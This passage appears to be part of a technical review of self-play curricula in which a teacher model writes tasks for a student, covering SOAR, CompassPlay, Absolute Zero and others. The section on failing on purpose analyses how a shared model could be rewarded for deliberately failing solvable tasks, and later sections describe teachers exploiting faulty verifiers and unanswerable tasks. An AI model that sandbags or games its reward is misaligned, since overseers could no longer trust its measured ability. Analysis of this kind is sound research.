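In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) measure the student's improvement by training it and then testing it. Their method, SOAR, is meant for a student whose problems are too hard to give it any training signal. To find such problems, they had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, answer each problem in three sets of competition mathematics (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench) 128 times, and kept only those it never solved. They set aside half of these for training and half for the final test. The teacher and student both start as copies of the same model.

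One round works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the system divides into four groups of 64. The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt is the same every time and only lists topics such as algebra and geometry.
2. A copy of the student trains on one group for 10 steps. The system repeats this four times for each group, making 16 short training runs.
3. Each trained copy answers 64 hard problems drawn from the training half. The reward for a group is the average gain in accuracy over the student's accuracy before training, and all 64 questions in the group receive it.
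4. The teacher's policy takes a gradient step, and the student goes back to its earlier parameters.

If the average reward over recent rounds exceeds 0.01, one of the copies trained on the best group becomes the new starting student, and the system saves that group's questions. Later groups then have to improve on a better student. Teachers trained without this step wrote less useful questions.

The reward is coarse. Solving one more problem out of 64 adds 0.0156, so an average gain of less than one problem is enough to replace the student. If the student solves none of the 64 beforehand, a group that harms it and a group that does nothing both get zero. The formula for the toy student explains why the gains are so small. On new attempts at the held-out MATH problems, the untrained student succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, p_ref(1 − p_ref) is about 0.003, less than 1/80 of its value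 at a success rate of one half. *GASP* makes the same criticism more generally, that the improvement reward can be sparse or noisy when the target questions are extremely hard.

The 0.3% success rate is also why the reward can work. A problem with that rate has about a two in three chance of going unsolved in all 128 attempts and passing the filter, so many of these problems were probably very hard for the student but not impossible.

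### What SOAR's questions were worth

Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions by training fresh students on them together with the hard problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Student's training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
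| Hard problems and 128 questions from a teacher with a difficulty reward | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Hard problems and 128 questions from SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Hard problems and the questions SOAR saved | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 MATH problems written by people | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

SOAR's questions roughly doubled the result of training on the hard MATH problems alone, and came close to what the same number of human-written problems achieved. But the students remained weak. With one attempt per problem, the saved questions raised their success rate on MATH from 0.5% to 1.7%.

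The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. It had apparently learned to choose useful questions more reliably than the original model. Some students trained on the original model's questions did as well as SOAR's students, but on average they did worse.

SOAR's questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teachers. Students trained on OlympiadBench's hard problems alone solved 6.9%. Those also given the questions SOAR saved while training on MATH solved 10.6%, and those given the questions it saved while training on HARP solved 12.0%.

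The gains might come from extra computation. Sundaram and colleagues tested this by giving the student four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem, which raised the result only to 12.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.4. But this run probably used much less computation than SOAR. Training one student took about 12 hours on 8 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, so four times the attempts would take roughly 400. One SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the training of fresh students.

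### Was the difficulty reward given a fair chance?

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that rewarding measured improvement, as SOAR does, works better than rewarding difficulty. With equal numbers of questions, SOAR's average advantage on MATH is 5 points, but the difficulty reward's results vary widely. Of the three teachers trained with the difficulty reward, one produced questions that taught students little or nothing on any of the three problem sets, while at least one other produced very effective questions. The four SOAR teachers gave much more similar results. The evidence that SOAR is more reliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats a difficulty reward when that reward works. On OlympiadBench, questions from the SOAR teachers trained on MATH did no better than those from the difficulty-rewarded teachers (9.0% versus 9.1%).

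The comparison also put the difficulty reward at a disadvantage. It used Absolute Zero's formula, which can score each question separately. But to match SOAR's procedure, Sundaram and colleagues gave every question the average score of its group of 64, so a good question in a poor group received a lower reward than a poor question in a good group. They also estimated each success rate from 32 attempts, which moves the reward's peak to a success rate of about 11%. A difficulty reward with individual scores and fewer attempts might have produced a steadier teacher.

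The difference is most plausibly due to variety. Sundaram and colleagues used the Vendi score to estimate the effective number of distinct ideas in 128 questions. Teachers rewarded for difficulty scored about 11, compared with 32 and 35 for SOAR's teachers on the two problem sets and 35 for the untrained model.

### Well-posed questions with wrong answers

SOAR has no way to check the teacher's answers, and most of them were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the saved questions. It rated 63% of them as well-posed, meaning complete and solvable, but found a correct answer for only about a third. One question from a SOAR run asked for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) without specifying what f(x) should equal. Teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more often, about 55% of the time, but their questions helped students less.

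Sundaram and colleagues take this as evidence that a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer, at least for a student that is stuck. Training the teacher also reduced the number of ambiguous questions, while arithmetic errors stayed as common or rose slightly. This fits their interpretation, because the reward would remove faults that make questions useless and leave harmless ones.

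A wrong answer can still give the student something to learn from, because the student earned 120 points for matching the teacher's answer, 10 for any final answer in the required box, and nothing without one. But this reward scheme can't explain SOAR's advantage over the untrained teacher, since students trained on the untrained teacher's questions could earn the same points.

The difficulty-rewarded teachers had more correct answers but far fewer kinds of question, and either difference could have affected the students. The difference in variety could therefore hide real harm from wrong answers. The finding would be stronger if Sundaram and colleagues had corrected the answers and trained new students on the same questions.

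### From a training run to an inner product

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) avoids the trial training runs by predicting their effect. Let θ be the student's parameters and L_ref(θ) its average loss on worked solutions to a set of reference problems. The prediction takes three steps:

1. Take a verified solution to the proposed task and compute g, the gradient of the student's loss on that solution. A small training step on the task would change the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the size of the step.
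2. For a small change in the parameters, the change in the reference loss is approximately the inner product of that change with the gradient g_ref of the reference loss. (To take an inner product, multiply the matching components of two vectors and add up the results.) This gives L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩.
3. The predicted improvement is therefore

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

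The error is of order η², so it becomes negligible for small steps. Training on the task should help with the reference problems if the two gradients point in similar directions, make almost no difference if they are at right angles, and do harm if they point in opposite directions.

The inner product also depends on how long the vectors are. Suppose the student has two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has an inner product of 0.8, and one with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3. The second task scores higher although it points further from the reference direction. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

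reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the better-aligned task now scores higher. The length of g is also a poor guide to the student's real progress, because the student learns from its own attempts and does not take this step.

The toy model suggests another reason for using the cosine. With a single skill, the gradient of the loss on a correct solution has size 1 − p, so the inner product is proportional to 1 − p, and rewarding it would bring back Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The cosine is 1 for every task, whatever its difficulty, because all the gradients point the same way. CompassPlay therefore uses a separate rule to control difficulty. In its coding experiments, the teacher earns the cosine only for tasks that the student solves in some but not all of eight attempts, and gets a fixed penalty for the rest.

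Graves and colleagues ran into the problem of gradient length in 2017, when they tried rewarding the gradient's squared length. The inner product reduces to this quantity when the proposed task is also the reference task. On the copying task, this reward did much worse than choosing tasks at random.

*CompassPlay*'s own test of the cosine is less conclusive. The cosine beat the inner product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics over the last quarter of training, but each was run only once, and the inner product was ahead in mathematics until about step 160. Both runs also used gradients estimated from the student's attempts, whereas the main method uses the loss on worked solutions.

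### How large is the gain over a difficulty reward?

The main experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop but changed only the teacher's reward. A 7-billion-parameter coder model was trained on programming tasks for 200 steps. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the teacher never saw. The table gives average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation across three runs.

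| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| CompassPlay | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |
| Gain over difficulty reward | 1.50 | 2.65 |

The gain in mathematics is larger than the gain in coding but less certain. With three runs each, the difference in mathematics has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The coding gain has a standard error of about 0.4 points and is 3.5 standard errors from zero. This is encouraging, though three runs are too few to estimate the variation between runs well. CompassPlay was ahead on all eight benchmarks, but the same three pairs of models produced all these results, so they are not independent. On one benchmark with 40 problems, the gain of 3.18 points amounts to little more than one problem.

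The gain was clearer in coding, which is odd because the reference problems were all mathematical. One explanation is that the cosine also discourages tasks that teach nothing general, but no experiment tested this. In mathematics, a single run with no teacher reward scored 48.03, slightly above the average for the difficulty reward.

CompassPlay also uses more compute per step, because it computes a gradient for each eligible task. A full run took 95 GPU-hours on average, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. The next table compares the two methods after the same amount of computation.

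| GPU-hours | Coding, difficulty reward | Coding, CompassPlay | Mathematics, difficulty reward | Mathematics, CompassPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.94 | 49.07 | 39.33 | 37.24 |
| 40 | 54.98 | 53.20 | 43.65 | 43.15 |
| 60 | 57.38 | 57.23 | 46.85 | 47.09 |
| 69 | 56.90 | 57.86 | 48.10 | 48.77 |

CompassPlay and the difficulty reward score about the same for most of the training, and the difficulty reward is sometimes ahead. At 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay leads by less than a point on both measures. Its final scores are higher partly because it trained for 95 GPU-hours, and nobody ran the difficulty reward for that long.

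### Fewer hours in Lean

The second experiment used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The student tried to prove 3,323 theorems, and the teacher wrote new ones for practice, each based on one the student had already proved. There was no outside reference set, so the student's proof of the starting theorem served as the reference. Because the teacher could raise the cosine by copying the starting theorem, the reward also included a factor for novelty.

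With CompassPlay, the student proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward. This took 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. By round 150, the student had proved 2,031 theorems with CompassPlay and 2,010 with the difficulty reward.

The saving looks much larger than the difference in theorems because progress had almost stopped, so even a few more theorems took many rounds. CompassPlay needed 57 rounds to get from the difficulty reward's final total to its own, a gain of about 21 theorems. With only one run per method, a slightly luckier run could have changed the saving considerably.

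### A cheaper reward than SOAR's

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with SOAR, using a new implementation built on Absolute Zero's training loop because SOAR had no public code. One SOAR run of 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours, more than a complete CompassPlay run of 200 steps. SOAR used about 11 times as much compute per step because each round required 16 short training runs. Those runs produced between two and four different rewards for 256 tasks, while CompassPlay gave each eligible task its own score.

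The difference in computation follows from SOAR's design and would be hard to avoid. The difference in accuracy is much weaker evidence against SOAR. The SOAR run finished at 42.15 in coding and 33.16 in mathematics, below the model's scores before any training, which suggests a problem with the new implementation rather than with SOAR's idea. The implementation departed from the original in five ways, including the student's training method, and ran for 20 rounds instead of 200. It also used SOAR for programming tasks that Python can check, whereas Sundaram and colleagues designed it for questions whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

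### Someone has to choose the reference tasks

Unlike methods that reward difficulty, SOAR and CompassPlay need reference tasks to define what the student should get better at. SOAR used several hundred problems with known answers from each of MATH and HARP, and CompassPlay used 32 problems with complete solutions.

This also makes the comparisons with difficulty rewards uneven. CompassPlay's teacher received information from 32 solved mathematics problems, which the teacher with the difficulty reward never had. *CompassPlay* did not test training the student directly on those problems while keeping the difficulty reward. SOAR's comparison is more even, because the students in both conditions also trained on the hard problems.

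SOAR needs only a final answer for each reference task, but it can't detect progress until the student begins to solve some of these tasks. CompassPlay needs a worked solution, which it uses to compute a useful gradient even for tasks the student always fails. It therefore suits tasks that are very hard for the student but already solved by someone else.

Neither method easily handles problems that nobody has solved. The Lean experiment aimed to improve the student on unproved theorems, which have no proofs from which to compute a gradient. Proofs of theorems the student had already mastered could provide one, but improvement on those theorems was no longer the goal. SOAR could in principle use unproved theorems as its reference, because Lean can recognize a correct proof, but the teacher would receive no reward until the student proved one of those theorems.

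## Whether difficulty rises over training, and what makes it rise

In the toy model, a teacher whose reward is highest at a certain gap between task difficulty and student skill has to set harder tasks whenever the student improves. The harder tasks help the student because its skill grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which falls quickly as the gap widens.

| Gap between difficulty and skill | p(1 − p) | Speed of learning, relative to no gap |
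|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 7% |

Compared with a task at the student's level, a task one unit too hard or too easy slows learning by only a fifth, but a task four units off in either direction makes learning about 14 times slower.

That ratio applies only while the gap stays at four. A student that keeps practising one fixed task gradually catches up with it, learns fastest when its skill matches the task's difficulty, and slows down again once the task is easy. Integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) over the skill gained gives the time this takes. Going from four units below the task to four units above it takes 125 units of time, compared with 8 × 4 = 32 if the difficulty rises with the student's skill, so raising the difficulty is about four times faster overall.

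### Too slow is safer than too fast

Suppose a teacher ignores the student's results and raises the difficulty at a steady 42% of the student's top learning speed. According to the table, the student learns at that pace when the gap is two units.

A gap of two units is stable if the student is ahead. If it pulls further ahead, the tasks become too easy, so it learns more slowly and the difficulty catches up. The student ends up solving 88% of its tasks, which is wasteful. If the student is two units behind, any further slip slows its learning and widens the gap, and it never recovers.

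A trained teacher can correct for setting tasks that are too hard or too easy, but only if some of its tasks earn more reward than others. When the student fails everything or solves everything, a difficulty reward is the same for every task. The teacher then depends on the occasional task that lands near the student's level. Suppose task difficulty follows a bell curve centred four units from the student's skill. With a standard deviation of one unit, about 2% of the tasks fall within two units of that skill. With a standard deviation of two, about 16% do. A teacher that varies the difficulty of its tasks more can therefore recover much more easily.

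### Is asymmetric self-play unstable?

Alice's stall in the maze, described earlier, is a case of the student getting too far ahead. Sukhbaatar and colleagues took the analysis by David Held, Carlos Florensa and others to mean that their own method is inherently unstable, so they objected to the sudden jump in Bob's ability.

The reply doesn't settle the matter. The size of the jump needed depends on how varied Alice's tasks are. In the scripted demonstration in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Alice took only 10 iterations to settle on one small cluster of positions just beyond Bob's reach, although many other positions would have earned her about as much. If Bob's reach grows past that cluster before she moves on, she loses all her rewards. His reach may also grow quickly while his parameters change slowly. In a maze, for example, learning to turn one corner could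 let him reach the whole corridor behind it.

Making Alice's actions more random or restarting her from a random policy would be a simple repair. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* argues that neither would be enough outside the demonstration, because Alice would need a policy as complex as Bob's to find anything he cannot do. This objection applies to teachers that carry out their own tasks, but a language model can make a question harder by adding a step, even if it couldn't answer the new question itself.

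Other results suggest that stalling is a risk but not inevitable. Florensa and colleagues compared GoalGAN with asymmetric self-play on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any point in an open area or a U-shaped maze. In both settings, self-play did better than random goals but learned more slowly than GoalGAN. The comparison left out the attempts used to train Alice, which would have roughly doubled self-play's total. To keep Alice from getting stuck, Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest using several Alices and discouraging them from behaving alike, but they leave this to later work.

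### Playing against older opponents

Plappert and colleagues had Alice and Bob play against past versions of each other in 20% of games, to make training more stable and prevent forgetting. Bob practises goals that the current Alice may have abandoned when he plays an earlier Alice, and Alice faces a student who fails more often when she plays an earlier Bob.

Playing a fifth of the games against an earlier Bob may also keep Alice from stalling. Alice earns 5 extra points when Bob fails. Suppose the current Bob has a skill of 10, the earlier Bob had a skill of 6, and Alice is setting tasks of difficulty 5. The current Bob solves 99% of them, so Alice's expected reward against him rises by only 0.03 points per unit of difficulty. The earlier Bob solves 73%, and the increase against him is 0.98 points. Even with only a fifth of the games, the earlier Bob provides 88% of Alice's incentive to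 set harder tasks. Above a difficulty of about 7, the current Bob provides most of it.

It is unclear how much the older opponents contributed in practice, because Plappert and colleagues did not test training without them. They did test training without imitation, its two safeguards or the five-goal episodes.

### Outdated estimates, forgotten goals and weak beginners

A teacher judges its tasks by the results of an earlier version of the student. GoalGAN labels each goal using the student's attempts from before its latest update. Florensa and colleagues also tried labelling each goal using three new attempts by the updated student, but learning improved only slightly.

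The toy model suggests why. If the student gains half a unit of skill in one round, its success rate on a task at its level rises from 0.50 to 0.62. GoalGAN estimates the success rate for most goals from at most four attempts, so the estimate for such a task has a standard deviation of at least 0.25, which is larger than the rise. Delay should matter more in systems like R-Zero, which trains the teacher and the student in separate stages. If the student gains two units of skill in one stage, its success rate on such a task rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

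Students can also forget easy goals that the teacher no longer sets. To prevent this, GoalGAN draws a third of each round's goals from a store of old ones. The store accepts a new goal only if it is far enough from those already there, which keeps out near-duplicates.

Almost every goal may be out of reach for an untrained student, so the teacher's reward may be zero everywhere. Florensa and colleagues let the untrained student attempt random goals, recorded the places it visited, and trained the goal generator to propose those places first. Alice, the teacher in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' method, doesn't need this preparation. She starts by moving at random, so she rarely gets far and her first tasks are easy.

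### Did the tasks really get harder?

If the teacher perfectly matches task difficulty to the student's ability, the student's success rate stays the same throughout training, so checking whether tasks are getting harder requires a measure that doesn't change as the student learns.

For GoalGAN, distance can measure difficulty. In the open area, Florensa and colleagues saw the goals form a widening ring around the starting point as the robot learned to walk farther. In the U-shaped maze, the goals moved to new parts of the maze. About 20% of the generated goals stayed in the intermediate range of difficulty as the robot improved, so the generator kept up with the student, although most of its goals fell outside that range.

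In the light-and-door maze, Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted how many objects Alice used before handing over to Bob. She used none at first, then one, and later two and three. Her turns also became longer. A random Alice never used more than one object, and she used one much less often. The upward trend is clear, but it comes from a single run, and the number of objects is a rough measure of difficulty.

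Plappert and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training. With two blocks, the same Bob tended to succeed less often against later Alices, while later Bobs succeeded more often against the same Alice. Holding one player fixed separates the change in the tasks from the change in the student. However, Bob may have failed on later goals because they were unfamiliar rather than harder, since he had trained mostly on goals from Alices at the same stage of training.

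A solver that has not trained on any of the tasks avoids this problem. Chae and colleagues used such a solver to study Absolute Zero's teacher. They collected 800 questions about program outputs, spread evenly over training. The trained 7-billion-parameter student and the coder model it started from each answered every question eight times. Questions from later in training were harder and drew longer answers, especially from the trained student.

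Questions can get harder without the student becoming able to do anything new. Chae and colleagues also gave the starting and trained models repeated attempts at coding and mathematics benchmarks. The trained model solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting model did slightly better when given many, though that difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mostly makes the student more likely to find solutions it could already reach. In the toy model this still counts as a gain in skill, because *p* rises.

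### Harder tasks without a difficulty reward

A student can learn a good deal even if the teacher chooses tasks without regard to the student's skill. Suppose the teacher picks difficulties at random from a range ten units wide. If the student's skill lies well inside that range, p(1 − p) averages about 0.1, so the student learns at 40% of its top speed. Matching difficulty perfectly to the student's skill would make learning only 2.5 times faster. This may partly explain why Graves and colleagues found random task choice so hard to beat.

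Random teaching works less well if it covers only part of the range of tasks. In the corridor of 25 cells, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had a random Alice step left or right with equal probability for 30 steps. Bob learned quickly at first, but ended up much worse than with a trained Alice because he never saw long journeys. Ignoring the ends of the corridor, 30 random steps take Alice about four cells from her starting point on average, and 12 or more cells only 4% of the time, whereas about 30% of Bob's target tasks covered at least 12 cells. With a trained Alice, the tasks grew longer and Bob did about as well as an agent with a tuned exploration bonus.

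This comparison shows that Alice's training helped, but a random walk is a weak baseline. Florensa and colleagues tested a stronger one by training GoalGAN's generator on every goal the student had attempted, whatever the result. The goals still spread outwards without the difficulty labels, because GoalGAN adds random noise to each goal, but the student learned more slowly.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* made a similar comparison without a learned teacher. Its method starts the student near the goal and finds new starting points by taking random actions from old ones. The student learned fastest when the method expanded only from starting points with success rates between 0.1 and 0.9. Expanding from all starting points, whatever their success rates, was slower but still better than choosing them at random from the whole space. With random starting points, a robot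 arm's success rate was only about 10% for placing a ring on a peg and 2% for inserting a key.

### How much does the teacher's reward add for language models?

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Absolute Zero that trained only the student. *CompassPlay* includes a similar "solve-only" run. The table's last column gives the improvement without a teacher reward as a percentage of the improvement with one.

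| Experiment | Before training | No teacher reward | Difficulty reward | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, general model, overall | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 82% |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 104% |

Training without a teacher reward still produced at least four fifths of the improvement. The clearest sign that the reward helps is in coding, where the solve-only run scored 1.0 to 3.1 points lower on all three benchmarks. But there was only one solve-only run. If solve-only runs vary as much as the three runs with the difficulty reward, the average gap of 1.9 points is 2.3 standard errors from zero, and with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time.

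The runs nearly tied in mathematics overall, but there were large differences on individual benchmarks. The solve-only run was 5.4 points ahead on MATH500 and 6.2 points behind on AMC23. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the 6.2-point gap amounts to two or three problems.

Calculating the teacher's reward also takes time. *CompassPlay*'s implementation estimates p̂ from attempts separate from those that train the student, and making them took 44% of each step with the difficulty reward. The solve-only run made these attempts too, although it had no teacher reward to calculate, so both versions took about 70 GPU-hours. Without them, it could have trained the student for about 1.8 times as many steps in the same time, which might have made the advantage of the difficulty reward even smaller.

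### An untrained teacher can still change

In these experiments, one model played both roles, so every update to the student also changed the teacher. As the model gets better at tracing programs, it may also start to write more complicated ones. Absolute Zero's prompts may have the same effect, since they include past tasks and an instruction to write something different. Chae and colleagues measured questions from a teacher trained with the difficulty reward, so their results can't show how much of the rise would have happened without that reward. Applying the same test to questions from a solve-only run would help answer this.

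Chae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without updating it in the teacher's role to study entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of the next token are. Entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher without the teacher's updates. They suspect that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network. If higher entropy also means more varied tasks, that variety could partly make up for an untrained teacher's failure to consider difficulty. Their conclusion that the teacher is "the critical component for improvement" goes further than their experiments show.

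Other comparisons did keep the teacher fixed. In the SPICE experiments, students taught by a fixed 32-billion-parameter model finished 1.9 to 4.2 points behind those trained with SPICE, but that teacher was also a different and larger model. In the SOAR experiments, questions from the original model helped students less on average than questions from a trained teacher. But SOAR rewards the teacher for the student's measured improvement, so this result is evidence for training the teacher, not for rewarding difficulty.

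Changing the reward's shape is a weaker test of its importance than removing it, because two sensible rewards may produce similar tasks. When Florensa and colleagues chose goals by learning progress instead of success rate, the robot learned about equally well. For the same reason, the 2% drop that Chae and colleagues found when they moved the peak of Absolute Zero's reward to a success rate of one half is limited evidence of how much the reward matters. With eight attempts, the original reward peaks at a success rate of 0.26, where the toy student learns at 77% of its top speed, so even perfect aim at one half would make it only 30% faster.

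### Could one model gain by failing on purpose?

If one model plays both roles, failing as the student could raise its reward as the teacher. Zhao and colleagues define a single objective for both roles, with a coefficient that sets the relative weight of the two rewards. The next table shows the sum of the two rewards, weighted equally, with an average student reward of *p*.

| Teacher's reward | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
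|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R-Zero | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1 |
| SPICE | 1.07 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.04 |

When one model is both teacher and student, some teacher rewards give it a reason to fail tasks it could solve. With the variance reward, the model's combined reward from both roles is highest when it solves every task. With Absolute Zero's reward, the teacher gains exactly what the student loses, so the total is the same at every success rate above zero. With R-Zero's and SPICE's rewards, a model that could solve a task every time would earn more in total by failing some of its attempts. R-Zero avoids this problem by training separate copies as teacher and student, but SPICE uses one model for both roles. Chae and colleagues also tried R-Zero's reward shape with a single model.

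However, the training method doesn't maximize this total directly. Let π(x) be the probability that the model proposes task *x*, and r(p) the teacher's reward. The full gradient of the teacher's expected reward is the average over tasks of

r(p) · ∇ log π(x) + r′(p) · ∇p.

The first term changes how likely the model is to propose the task, and the second changes how well the model solves it. Absolute Zero's reward is r(p) = 1 − p, so the second term is −∇p, which would train the student to fail.

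Absolute Zero's updates leave out the second term. The tokens of a proposed task receive only the teacher's reward, and the tokens of an attempt receive only the student's. Chae and colleagues describe the system as keeping a separate baseline for each of the six combinations of role and task type. It compares a failed attempt with the student's other results on that type of task, so the update makes the failure less likely. This would be true even if the model failed on purpose to earn a larger reward as the teacher. That reward would make the model more likely to propose the task again, but it would not reinforce the decision to fail.

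Shared parameters can still cause accidental interference, since an update that improves the teacher may make the student worse. The 2017 experiments and Plappert and colleagues' robot experiments avoided this by giving Alice and Bob separate parameters. With a shared model, preventing deliberate failure depends on training each role only on its own reward. If a system gave the combined reward to every token, or searched for the parameters with the highest total reward, training could favor a student that fails on purpose.

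## Unsolvable, ambiguous and wrongly marked tasks

A student may solve a task half the time because the task is moderately hard, but also because the student is guessing, choosing between two readings of an unclear question, or benefiting from a faulty verifier. In the last three cases, the task still earns the teacher a high difficulty reward, although practising it teaches the student nothing useful.

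### A coin flip never gets easier

Suppose the teacher writes a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random, and the student must predict the output of a fresh run at every attempt. Whatever the student answers, its success rate stays at 0.5. A group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99.2% of the time, so the student's parameters change after almost every group, but the changes are noise. In the formula ∇p = p(1 − p) · (g₊ − g₋), the first factor is at its maximum, but the second is zero because lucky guesses don't differ systematically from unlucky ones.

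An ordinary task earns the teacher less reward as the student improves. In the toy model, a task at the student's level has a variance reward of 0.25, which drops to 0.018 once the student has gained four units of skill. The coin flip still earns 0.25, so a teacher that has learned to write coin flips can keep earning that reward without writing anything harder.

With Absolute Zero's reward, a four-option question with no knowable answer is even better for the teacher, because the teacher earns 0.65, close to the maximum, when the student guesses blindly.

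The next table compares the coin flip with an ordinary task that the student also solves half the time. The regret rows assume a second solver that is two units more skilled than the student in the toy model, though the extra skill doesn't help it predict the coin flip.

| Teacher's reward | Ordinary task | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute Zero, 8 attempts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
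| R-Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, from average scores | 0.38 | 0 |
| Regret, from the second solver's best of 8 attempts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Student's true improvement | above 0 | 0 |

Regret filters out the coin-flip task only if it compares average scores. PAIRED used the second solver's best score, and at least one of eight guesses is almost certain to be right. A reward for improvement also filters out the task on average, because practice doesn't help the student with this task or any other, though a single measurement could be positive by luck.

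### How wrong marks change the success rate

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones, both at random. The measured success rate is then

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, an impossible task has an average measured success rate of 0.05. Under Absolute Zero's reward, with eight attempts, the teacher then earns 0.29 on average for that task instead of nothing. Wrong rejections make mastered tasks look harder. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct attempts, the teacher earns 0.20 on average for a task that the student always solves.

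The gradient of p′ is (1 − a − b) times the gradient of *p*. Random errors therefore weaken the student's training signal without changing its direction, as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Rad and others that learning reverses when the sum is more than 1, and an experiment by Plesner and others in which training with up to 15% wrong marks achieved most of the performance of training with correct ones. Both results are for fixed sets of tasks, but a teacher can make the problem worse by learning to write the kinds of task that the verifier marks wrongly.

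Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, answers with the phrase are rewarded more often, and the student learns to include it.

### When agreement stands in for truth

Ambiguous questions are a particular problem for R-Zero, whose pseudo-labels are the student's most common answers. Suppose the teacher asks, "How many months have 28 days?" The student answers "1" in five of ten attempts, taking the question to mean exactly 28 days, and "12" in the other five, taking it to mean at least 28. The teacher gets the maximum reward of 1. Judged by agreement alone, this ambiguous question looks the same as a hard one that the student gets right half the time.

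Huang and colleagues filter the questions before training the student. In each iteration, the teacher writes 8,000 questions, the student answers each one ten times, and a question is kept only if between three and seven answers match the most common one. They argue that the filter also improves quality, because very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the label is unreliable. Without the filter, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

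The filter removes questions whose answers are widely scattered, but it keeps the question about months, which has exactly the level of agreement that the teacher is rewarded for. The filter's upper limit also removes questions with eight or more matching answers, whose labels are most likely to be correct.

A wrong pseudo-label trains the student to repeat its mistake. Suppose the student gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer will usually become the label, and training will make it more common. This increases agreement among the student's answers, which looks like progress in the training log.

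Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third. They attribute the decline to harder questions, which make the majority vote less reliable. The teacher's reward probably adds to the decline, because it favours questions on which the vote is close. *AERO* (2026) describes a self-play system that also has no external verifier. The system accepts an answer when independent lines of reasoning lead to it. As the tasks became more complex, its labels stayed more accurate than majority votes, especially in later rounds, when voting reinforced mistakes shared across attempts.

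Label accuracy can also rise from round to round, as it did in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), where a model labelled questions from an existing collection. No teacher moved the questions towards the limits of the model's ability, so the model's votes could become more reliable as it improved.

It is harder to tell how much the wrong labels harm training. When Huang and colleagues trained for more iterations, models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one iteration and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Wrong labels are a plausible cause but not the only one, and SOAR's students improved even though most of their teacher's answers were wrong. *AERO* offers a more direct test. Its 7-billion-parameter model had an overall score of 45.7 before training, 48.5 after training with the usual labels and 46.9 after training with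 majority-vote labels. Switching to majority votes therefore removed more than half of the improvement, although both scores after training are the best of five rounds.

Correct labels would not solve every problem with the reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) uses R-Zero's framework to train a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools. The paper objects that R-Zero's reward "captures only how confused the solver is", and not whether a question needs a tool.

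### Seven runs with and without a gate

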